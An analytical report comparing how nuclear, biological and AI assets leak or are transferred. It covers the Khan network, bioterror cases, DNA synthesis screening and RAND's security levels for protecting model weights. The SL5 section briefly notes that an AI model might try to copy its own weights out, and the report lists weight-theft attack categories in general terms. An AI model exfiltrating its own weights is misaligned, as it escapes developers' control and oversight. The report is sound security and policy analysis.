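Analysts disagree about how much Khan's customers gained. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran* quotes John Chipman, head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, as saying that the sales helped Iran make significant advances. Montgomery argues that the network on balance slowed its customers down. The stolen plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Buyers got used and broken parts without the experience needed to make them work. Pakistan itself took about six years to finish its eventual centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler one at home took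 an average of two. Because the customers all used similar equipment, exposing one gave intelligence agencies clues about the others, and those clues later helped the agencies sabotage Iran's plant. North Korea did better than the rest, but its first test used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

Chipman and Montgomery could both be right, because Chipman was describing how far Iran had come by 2007, while Montgomery is comparing the result with what Iran might have managed by another route. Montgomery's comparison is more useful for judging how much harm a transfer does, but it depends on guessing what a country would have done without help.

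### Theft, insider dealing or state transfer?

Khan's sales to three other governments were deliberate transfers if Pakistan's leaders knew of and approved them, and otherwise leakage through insider theft. The centrifuges, customers and payments would be the same in either case.

In *The A. Q. Khan network*, Clary (2005) calls the Khan affair the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes his conclusion that Khan was "largely a free actor" who traded without the state's authorisation. Clary reasons that the trade carried too much danger and too little benefit for Pakistan, while money was piling up in the accounts of Khan and his partners in Dubai, Switzerland and elsewhere.

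Albright and Fitzpatrick take a position between Clary's and Kroenig's, and judge each deal separately.

| Transfer | Judgements about official approval | How it would be classified |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco's plans to Pakistan | Nobody claims the owners agreed | Insider theft |
| Centrifuges to North Korea | Kroenig and Albright: at least some support from above. Clary: none | Deliberate transfer, or insider theft |
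| Centrifuges to Iran | Kroenig: approved. Albright: mostly not. Clary: not | Disputed, and perhaps a mixture |
| Plant and weapon design to Libya | Kroenig: approved. Albright, Fitzpatrick and Clary: not | Probably insider theft |

Even for a single customer, Iran, it is hard to tell whether the transfer was deliberate or the result of weak custody. The IISS concluded that Khan "probably had some signal, if not explicit permission" from his superiors, but it knew of no clear directive. A signal is difficult to classify because a general who tells a scientist that he would not mind if Iran got some help has neither ordered a transfer nor been the victim of a theft.

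Whether a transfer counts as deliberate state policy also depends on whose approval counts as the state's. Aslam Beg, a former army chief, has said that Pakistan wanted to limit American influence by strengthening America's enemies, a motive very close to the one Kroenig's theory predicts. But Beg left his post in 1991, before the main deals with Libya and North Korea, and an army chief's policy is not necessarily the government's. Pakistan denies authorising any transfers. Khan took the blame on television, but has since said at different times that he had authorisation and that the network acted without his active participation. According to the Carnegie summary, neither side has offered proof.

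More evidence is unlikely to emerge. Pakistan has allowed only its military to question Khan, and in 2006 the government declared the case closed. Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, criticises that decision for hiding how far state agencies were involved. Mishra was writing for an Indian defence institute, which had its own reasons to suspect Pakistan, but the complaint is fair. A government whose technology had been stolen would normally want outsiders to see the evidence, unless the evidence was embarrassing for some other reason.

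Without documents, analysts tend to judge whether Pakistan approved Khan's transfers by their view of its interests. Clary thinks the state had too little to gain, so he infers that it did not approve. Kroenig argues that a weak state gains by arming the enemies of a strong one, which makes approval easier to believe. Using the Khan case as evidence for either theory is therefore partly circular, because the theory has already helped to classify the case. The classification could also affect Kroenig's finding about money. According to Albright, the members of the network mostly wanted profit, so if the Libyan sale was private, it fits the economic explanation. Removing that sale would reduce Kroenig's 14 pairs to 13, and removing all three Pakistani pairs, as Clary's account implies, would still leave 11 in which one state helped another.

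Whether the Khan case was weak custody or deliberate transfer matters for policy. If Khan acted alone, Pakistan needed to supervise him better. Montgomery says he had little or no oversight. Even a willing government would have found him difficult to supervise, because it had hired him to evade other countries' export controls, and someone who is good at buying in secret can also sell in secret. If Pakistan's leaders approved his sales, other governments needed to threaten or bargain with them instead. Speakers at the Carnegie discussion doubted that threats to hold such suppliers accountable were credible, partly because many suppliers have nuclear weapons.

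### Missiles for armed groups

Governments have given powerful conventional weapons to groups they don't fully control. In the 1980s the United States supplied Afghan fighters with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to use against Soviet forces. Iran has armed Hezbollah in Lebanon with rockets and missiles for decades, and has supplied missiles and drones to the Houthis in Yemen.

In these cases, as in the nuclear transfers between states, the supplier and recipient had a common enemy. They also suggest that a government may arm a group even when others know about it. Iran's role has been public knowledge for years, but Iran has continued because it judged the likely punishment bearable.

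The same government has good reasons, besides fear of retaliation, not to hand over a nuclear weapon. A sponsor can punish a disobedient group by cutting off the ammunition, spare parts and training it needs to keep fighting, but a group with one nuclear bomb needs nothing more to use it. The sponsor also has thousands of rockets but at most a few warheads to spare. Sponsors can lose control even of conventional weapons. After Soviet troops left Afghanistan, the United States spent years trying to buy back unused Stinger missiles.

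Kroenig's theory supports the same conclusion, although his data include no armed groups. A sponsor is usually stronger than the group it sponsors and wants to stay that way. If Hezbollah had a nuclear weapon, Iran would find it much harder to give Hezbollah orders. Kroenig argues that governments should punish transfers to non-state groups more severely than transfers to states.

But the record on conventional weapons is less reassuring. Iran first gave Hezbollah simple rockets and later added guided missiles, as it found that it could tolerate the consequences of each step. A sponsor's restraint therefore depends on which transfers it expects to be severely punished, and it can learn from experience that it has been too cautious.

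## Biological agents: insiders, suppliers and state programmes

Governments have armed groups with rockets and missiles, but the attackers in the best-known cases of biological terrorism were not supplied by a government. One was probably a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Others bought bacteria from ordinary suppliers, and a wealthy Japanese cult collected some in the wild. Only the first case resembles recorded nuclear thefts, and Bunn's four acquisition paths do not cover the others.

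### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted at least four letters containing anthrax bacteria to addresses in New York and Washington. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports 22 anthrax cases between 4 October and 20 November, five of them fatal.

Scientists identified the strain as Ames, but many laboratories had it. *Opening Statement by Alice P. Gast* explains that it had spread widely after an initial shipment to USAMRIID, the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. The FBI compared Ames samples from laboratories around the world with the bacteria in the letters and connected the letters to one flask at USAMRIID. By 2007 investigators had traced the material to a batch that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had made and looked after, according to the official summary quoted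 in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation, Harvard Poll Questions Public's Preparedness for Anthrax Attack* (2010). Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The FBI closed it in February 2010, cleared the other scientists and concluded that only Ivins could have carried out the attack.

In September 2008, the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent review of the laboratory work. A committee of outside scientists, chaired by Gast, began the review in July 2009 and published its report in February 2011. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the FBI had identified the strain correctly, but that the scientific evidence alone could not support a definite conclusion about where the anthrax came from. The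 FBI replied, in the Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review*, that it had never relied on science alone and that the committee had not examined the traditional detective work. The two positions are compatible, and the committee did not clear Ivins.

The ranking of paths depends more on whether the FBI found the right flask than on whether it named the right man. If it was right about the flask but wrong about the man, the attacker was still very probably someone with authorised access to the flask, or someone helped by such a person. If it was also wrong about the flask, the possible sources include every laboratory that held the strain, and a burglar or a foreign government becomes harder to rule out.

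On the FBI's account, this was an insider case unlike any in the nuclear record. Smirnov and the officers at Sevmorput stole uranium and then had to look for a buyer, which is when nuclear smugglers usually get caught. Ivins would have needed no buyer, because he had access to the material, knew how to prepare it and could post it himself.

The investigation also took about six years to reach the flask, even though the victims were American and the source turned out to be in Maryland. Any retaliation that depended on the laboratory result would have had to wait that long. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a more recent assessment by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which found that biological attribution has improved since 2001 but that the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next attack.

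### Customers with a plausible story

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant food with bacteria in the nearby town of The Dalles to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The commune's medical laboratory had bought the bacteria from a commercial medical supplier, as such laboratories do for routine tests. Health officials at first blamed careless food handlers. Investigators uncovered the attack about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused former aides and police searched the commune.

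In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit that provides cultures to researchers. He claimed to represent a laboratory, but his impatient calls about the delivery made the staff suspicious, and police recovered the vials. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because private individuals could then legally own plague bacteria. Nobody established that he had planned an attack. The following year Congress ordered controls on transfers of the most dangerous agents.

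These purchases are hard to classify as either leakage or deliberate transfer, because the suppliers handed over the bacteria willingly but were mistaken about who was asking or why. Better locks would not have prevented the sales. A supplier can protect itself only by checking its customers, and the Rajneeshees might have passed a fairly strict check, since they had a real laboratory with a real use for the product.

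### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that also tried to buy nuclear weapons, had plenty of money and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s its members collected bacteria in the wild, hoping to obtain a toxin. They also acquired anthrax, but it turned out to be a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. In 1992 the cult's leader took followers to Zaire, reportedly in part to look for the Ebola virus, but there is no evidence that they found it. None of Aum's biological attacks is known to have killed anyone, and the cult used a chemical weapon when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

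Analysts who think skill is the main obstacle to bioterrorism often cite Aum, which obtained bacteria without stealing them and still failed. That is a fair reading of its work on toxins. Its anthrax failure is less clear evidence, since the cult had the wrong strain and might have done more harm with the right one. Controls on dangerous strains could therefore be useful even when the species exists in nature.

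### The Soviet programme and the state path

The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme, violating the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes the programme's worst known accident, a 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later found that the victims lay in a line downwind of a military plant.

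When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of the programme's scientists faced unemployment or unpaid wages. Western governments feared that some would sell their expertise or take cultures with them. The United States and its partners paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research and improved security at their institutes, much as they did at the nuclear laboratories. In 1998 the New York Times reported that Iranian recruiters had approached many of these scientists and that a few had gone to work in Iran. It is not established that they helped with weapons, but if they did, the recipient was a state.

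There is no documented case of a government giving a biological weapon to a terrorist group, or of a terrorist group using a culture from the Soviet programme. The lack of known government transfers is about as informative as it is for nuclear weapons. The lack of known attacks with Soviet cultures is much less reassuring, because someone could have carried a culture out in the 1990s without anyone finding that it was missing.

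The arguments that governments would not make such a transfer are also weaker than in the nuclear case. Bunn argues that a state making a nuclear transfer would be giving up its greatest military power, but a state that shares a bacterial culture can keep growing its own. Lieber and Press rely on a short list of possible suppliers and a high chance of attribution, but many countries have laboratories that could supply a dangerous agent, and an outbreak may look natural for some time. A government would still have to fear a group it could not control and, with a contagious disease, an epidemic among its own people. Still, the case for ranking the state path last for biological agents has to rest more on the lack of known cases and less on deterrence.

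### Why guarding the stock achieves less

Checking stock against records, as nuclear inspectors do, doesn't work for biological agents that can be grown. Laboratory staff grow more of a culture when they need it and destroy it when they have finished, so the quantity changes during ordinary work. A thief needs only a trace, which can multiply later, and the remaining stock still looks complete, as a file of model weights does after someone has copied it.

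Counting vials has some use because it can show that a whole container is missing or reveal one that nobody knew about. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. No current inventory listed them, so if someone had taken them before then, nobody would have reported a loss.

Many dangerous agents also occur naturally, and ordinary medical and veterinary laboratories often find them. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, received 1,484 reports in 2024 from laboratories that had identified one in a specimen. More than half of the specimens came from human patients. A laboratory that isn't registered to keep the agent must register, transfer the agent to a laboratory that is registered, or destroy it. Until then, it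 holds the agent without the security checks that registered laboratories undergo.

Smallpox is the main exception. It no longer circulates, and the only declared stocks are at one American and one Russian laboratory, so custody of those stocks matters almost as much as custody of HEU.

DNA synthesis weakens even that exception. Companies make DNA to order from a customer's sequence, and some laboratories have benchtop machines that do the same. The Federal Select Agent Program's list of regulated agents includes a reconstructed version of the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists rebuilt from its genetic sequence, without a live sample, decades after it had disappeared from nature. Recreating a virus this way takes considerable expertise, and no known attacker has done it. But because it is possible, a government could guard every existing sample perfectly and still leave a route to the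 agent, whereas perfectly guarded uranium would be out of a terrorist group's reach.

### Reported thefts, losses and releases

American laboratories must report thefts, losses and releases of regulated agents. The Federal Select Agent Program's latest published annual figures are for 2024. The 2018 figures come from USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022).

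| Category | Meaning | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone takes an agent without authorisation | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | A laboratory cannot account for an agent | 8 | 9 |
| Release | A worker may have been exposed, or an agent has got past the primary containment barriers | 193 | 273 |

Releases are mostly a safety problem. They typically result from needle injuries, spills and bites from infected animals, not from someone new deliberately acquiring the agent. In 2024, 190 of the 273 releases came from laboratories outside the registered system, where staff may learn what was in a sample only after handling it. None led to illness.

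That leaves nine incidents that bear on proliferation, and even these seem to have ordinary causes. In one, the laboratory found the missing agent after notifying the FBI. The programme attributes the other eight to poor record-keeping, such as staff using up or destroying material without updating the inventory. The programme also told the FBI of two cases in which laboratories found agents they had not recorded or had kept outside registered space. These discrepancies matter because the theft of a vial could look much the same at first.

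An earlier report by HHS and USDA counted 83 thefts, losses and releases between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year, compared with 282 in 2024. Nearly all of the 2024 incidents were releases, and most came from unregistered laboratories, so the total depends heavily on how diligently hospitals report accidents. The increase therefore does not show that custody has become thirteen times worse.

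The zero for theft deserves the same caution. If the FBI is right about Ivins, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history would not have produced a theft report at the time, because the man responsible for the flask misused its contents himself. Other lapses have also gone unnoticed for years. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* points out that the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad for years, and that officials found some unlicensed laboratories only by accident.

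### How analysts rank the paths

In 2008 a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent advised the government, in *World at Risk*, to worry more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists acquiring biological expertise. A working scientist already has the agent and the experience. The anthrax letters support putting insiders first, and so does Aum's failure, if the cult failed for lack of skill.

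In 2001 Bush ranked states as the main source of risk for both biological and nuclear weapons. No documented transfer supports that ranking, although the argument that deterrence would stop states from transferring weapons is weaker for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Both sides pay less attention to theft by outsiders. None of the well-known attackers broke into a laboratory, since they could order what they wanted or collect it outdoors.

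More recent work on DNA synthesis ranks suppliers near the top. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes the companies that turn a customer's file into a physical product as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is less convinced that there is a single chokepoint. She warns that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science.

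Much of this disagreement is about whether skill or material is harder to get. If skill is scarce, it makes sense to watch the few people who have it, most of whom work in laboratories. If skill is becoming common, for example because AI systems can coach beginners, more people could use a supplier's product, and checks on suppliers become more valuable. The evidence on coaching is mixed. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND studied transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that language models often gave wrong advice. They concluded that more than a lack of hands-on experience had held the novices back. Better models might give better advice, so the trial is not a reliable guide to later systems.

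| Path | Best-known case | Main American safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Vetting and monitoring of staff |
| Purchase of cultures | Rajneeshees, 1984; Harris, 1995 | Registration of laboratories and approval of transfers |
| Collection from nature | Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s | None at the source |
| DNA synthesis | No known attack | Screening of orders and customers |
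| Outsider theft | No well-known attack | Physical security |
| Provision by a state | No documented case | Deterrence and the 1972 treaty |

### Vetting the staff

The United States treats insiders as a serious danger. Everyone who wants access to a regulated agent must pass an FBI security risk assessment, an electronic records check. Approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people had it at the end of 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals that year and barred 18 people, or about one for every 234 it approved. The most common reason, in seven cases, was unlawful presence in the country.

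A check of this kind can keep out people with a disqualifying record, but it is poorly suited to finding a trusted scientist with a clean record who later decides to misuse his access, which is what the FBI believes happened in 2001. Since 2012, regulations have therefore required laboratories with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, to assess staff more closely and keep monitoring them. About half of the 230 registered organisations hold Tier 1 agents. Security there depends heavily on colleagues noticing that something is wrong and being willing to report it.

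### Screening the orders

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US policy on synthesis screening from voluntary guidance in 2010 to funding requirements under President Biden, which an executive order reversed in May 2025. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, check orders for dangerous sequences and report the ones that raise concern. New benchtop machines must block jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and researchers or whole institutions that violate it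 can lose their federal funding.

Such a policy is most useful against people who have some skill but no authorised access to the agent they want. It does much less to stop insiders. A supplier would approve a scientist at a respected university with a plausible project, and even the Rajneeshees' laboratory would have had some paperwork to show. The policy also cannot stop a government that makes its own DNA.

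It also leaves out buyers who don't take federal money, which is a weakness if the main worry is terrorist groups, since few of them would seek research grants. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes, in 王's account, that companies will extend the checks to every customer, making things harder for skilled people acting alone. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do so, but NTI notes that those with only private customers have little reason to accept the cost. In February 2026 senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate and House bills and cover all suppliers. Foreign suppliers are harder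 to reach, though Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that many may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Bunn's point that thieves choose the weakest site also applies to suppliers. Monrad and his colleagues want more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened and 90 percent of those were competent, 28 percent of companies would still fill a dangerous order. A buyer who chose a company at random would fail 72 percent of the time and might be investigated by the FBI, but one who knew which companies were lax would succeed every time. Monrad and his colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures that keep attackers unsure which companies those are.

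Screening software also needs constant patching. The Hindustan Times describes a 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past such software in computer tests. Nobody showed that the designs would have been dangerous, and the companies had fixes ready before publication.

Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would help against an outbreak whether the agent came from an insider, a supplier, a government or an animal, so their value depends much less on ranking the risks correctly. There is no equivalent for a nuclear explosion, which does most of its damage before hospitals can respond.

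## Threat analyses of AI developers: who could steal model weights

A developer may never notice that its model's weights have been stolen, because copying them leaves the originals in place. Its security therefore has to prevent the copying. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines who could steal a leading developer's weights and what it would take to stop them.

RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them avoids most of the cost of building the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can remember. The files for a leading model take up terabytes, and few people need to read all of them directly.

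### How RAND matched defences to attackers

RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal weights. Attackers have already used most of them against computer systems. RAND also included some newer AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented considered likely.

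The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer break-ins: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, attacking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar ways of reaching protected data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and planting a job candidate. RAND also counts distillation as a vector.

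RAND then defined five classes of attacker by their resources, and a security level meant to stop each one.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Level | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
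| Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | SL3 | Tight limits on staff access, an insider-threat programme |
| Standard state operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | An isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

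An insider has far less money than the third row suggests, but already has access. RAND also puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in this class. A developer would therefore need roughly SL3 protection to stop a terrorist group from stealing the weights itself, but this would not stop a state from stealing them and passing them on.

The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. RAND combined their ratings by judgement, without calculating an exact average, and set aside claims that contradicted known cases. If a vector scored above 1 for a class, defences against it had to appear by the corresponding security level. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one state class, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

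Each score applies to a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, unless the vector targets a specific defence. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if finishing the theft would take other methods. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a well-guarded developer would probably lose its weights. Attackers can also try again, so a low score is only partly reassuring. Twenty independent operations, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

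The estimates are least certain for the most dangerous attackers. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, whose best methods may stay secret for years. RAND suspects that its assessment is too low because of this secrecy.

### What the levels leave out

RAND ranks attackers by what they could do. Unlike Bunn, it does not estimate how many groups will try or which path they will choose, so its scores can't be used to calculate the probability that someone will steal a model's weights in a given year.

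RAND's classes of attacker do not show whether insider theft is more likely than outsider theft, the comparison Bunn makes for uranium. RAND puts disgruntled employees and criminal hackers in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment, although some of the defences differ. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

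RAND's method also assumes that the holder wants to keep the weights secret, so a developer could meet every requirement of SL5 and still publish them. The method excludes models whose weights nobody considers critical to protect, and RAND notes that guarding particular copies is pointless once the developer has published the model. RAND advises developers to consider a model's risks before publishing it, but does not estimate how often they will publish dangerous ones. It discusses deliberate sharing only in terms of securing the weights when another organisation runs the model on its own premises.

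Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights secretly, but a developer's own government could also obtain them. RAND says that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations there. If officials ordered a company to hand over its weights, the company would do so knowingly but not freely, which fits neither leakage nor deliberate transfer very well.

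### Who chooses the threat?

Governments usually decide which attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat. They give the operator a "design basis threat", which describes these attackers, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from insiders. In the United States, mock attacks test whether the guards at nuclear power plants can defeat them. American rules do not require a commercial plant to be designed to withstand an attack by a foreign enemy, because national defence is the government's job.

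RAND's levels are voluntary, and to meet the top two, a private company must be able to resist foreign intelligence services. The company can raise its security as its models become more dangerous, which planning for a fixed threat does not encourage. But the company also decides how much security is enough, even though it pays for the protection and other people may suffer most of the harm from a theft. RAND wrote the levels partly so that outsiders could question such decisions.

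AI may move closer to the nuclear arrangement. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes a standard that would begin with current best practice and later cover sophisticated state attackers. Governments could then require it in their purchasing and export rules. The law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a first public draft of basic recommendations for data centres that train and run AI, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency.

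### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A rival with enough computing power may not need to steal weights if it can learn how to train an equally good model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to this know-how, which includes new model designs, training techniques and ways of running models more efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

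The study lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, based on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. Most also apply to weights. Six are new, including coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning secrets from former employees. None of these would help much in copying a file of several terabytes, but they could be enough to steal an important technique, which may fit into a few sentences.

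A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and many engineers need to know them for their work. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how the finished model behaves. The experts were most worried about human intelligence gathering and careless talk, which technical controls can't prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, so that each person has only part of the company's knowledge. This is awkward for researchers, who often work by combining ideas from different areas.

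Whether know-how is more valuable than weights depends on the thief. A thief can use stolen weights immediately. Using a stolen training method takes chips, data and good engineers, but the method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, so it is mainly useful to states and rival companies. But some techniques for improving a finished model need few resources, and a small group could apply them to a model that a developer has already published.

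A company may protect its weights at level 4 but its know-how only at level 2. That could be sensible if the main fear is a terrorist group that could never train a frontier model. A state with plenty of chips could use stolen know-how to train its own model, so guarding the weights well might only delay it.

### What security experts would do first

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. This strategy would direct deterrent threats at the thief, whereas those in the nuclear debate are mostly directed at a government that might supply terrorists or guard its material badly. Before anyone could carry out a threat against the thief, the victim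 would have to notice that its weights had been copied and work out who did it.

The strategy is not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, a ranking that also considers how difficult each priority is and how much others are already doing. An open library of security guidance ranks first. Government-supported background checks for AI company staff rank tenth, and would help against insiders whom ordinary commercial checks miss. The only two priorities on both lists are sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence.

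Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and the agenda recommends more of both. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The rankings came from the experts rather than the authors, although Irregular's researchers helped design the process. Irregular's commercial interest doesn't easily explain why deterrence ranked first, since the company doesn't sell it.

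### What developers promise

Developers' public security commitments mostly concern attackers less capable than a determined state. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's third class, while others have made no public security commitments. The report adds that current security may not be enough against sophisticated attackers, and that companies lack governments' classified intelligence about these attackers.

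Such promises can change, as they did at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its original 2023 policy made what it calls "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help create dangerous weapons, for example, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. By May 2025, one of its higher standards, ASL-3, required the company to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who tried to steal weights (Anthropic). That standard leaves out both of RAND's state classes. It is also unclear whether it covers an employee who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service, since he is both an insider and a state attacker.

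Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. The latest edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and sets out the company's own safety roadmap separately. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic feared less responsible companies could take the lead if it alone accepted very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require those measures. Levi similarly objected to punishing states whose nuclear material is stolen, because a government that expects punishment may hide the theft.

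AI companies' safety commitments also vary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The scores cover all kinds of safety measures and predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. They also measure only what companies have written down, so a company with a low score might still protect its model weights well.

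The wording matters more for predicting what a company will do. Most of the policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, and several measure risk against what competitors are doing, so those policies could all loosen together. California now requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law makes a promise more credible but may encourage companies to promise less.

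### Can a developer keep out a top state?

In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected developers to need help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operations.

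People who want to build SL5 accept that it does not exist yet. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, proposes that work on the most sensitive models take place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would sit in smaller enclaves that run only approved code, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

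A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if other defences failed. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about three months, which would give the defenders time to notice. But the limit would also apply to the developer's own staff, who would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, according to the draft.

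Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether it can secure long-distance links between sites. They also know of no reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden attacks by a sophisticated adversary. An AI model might also try to copy its own weights out. They treat this as a kind of insider threat, but the first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

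RAND has since become more optimistic about a narrower task. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says that developers could already use proven technology to build highly secure centres for running finished models. These centres would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so they would suit national security work better than a popular chatbot. This is compatible with RAND's earlier judgement, because guarding a finished model for a few users is much easier than guarding one that researchers change every day and millions of people use over the internet.

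The remaining dispute is largely about the burden that security would impose. Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limiting a system's output would barely affect legitimate users or severely harm them. In the later work on know-how, people who wanted strong security and people who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

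The Task Force expects a developer whose AI can do most AI research to gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it, so losing customers by cutting the model off from the internet would matter less than it does now. Timing is a weakness in this plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the earliest year in the Task Force's target.

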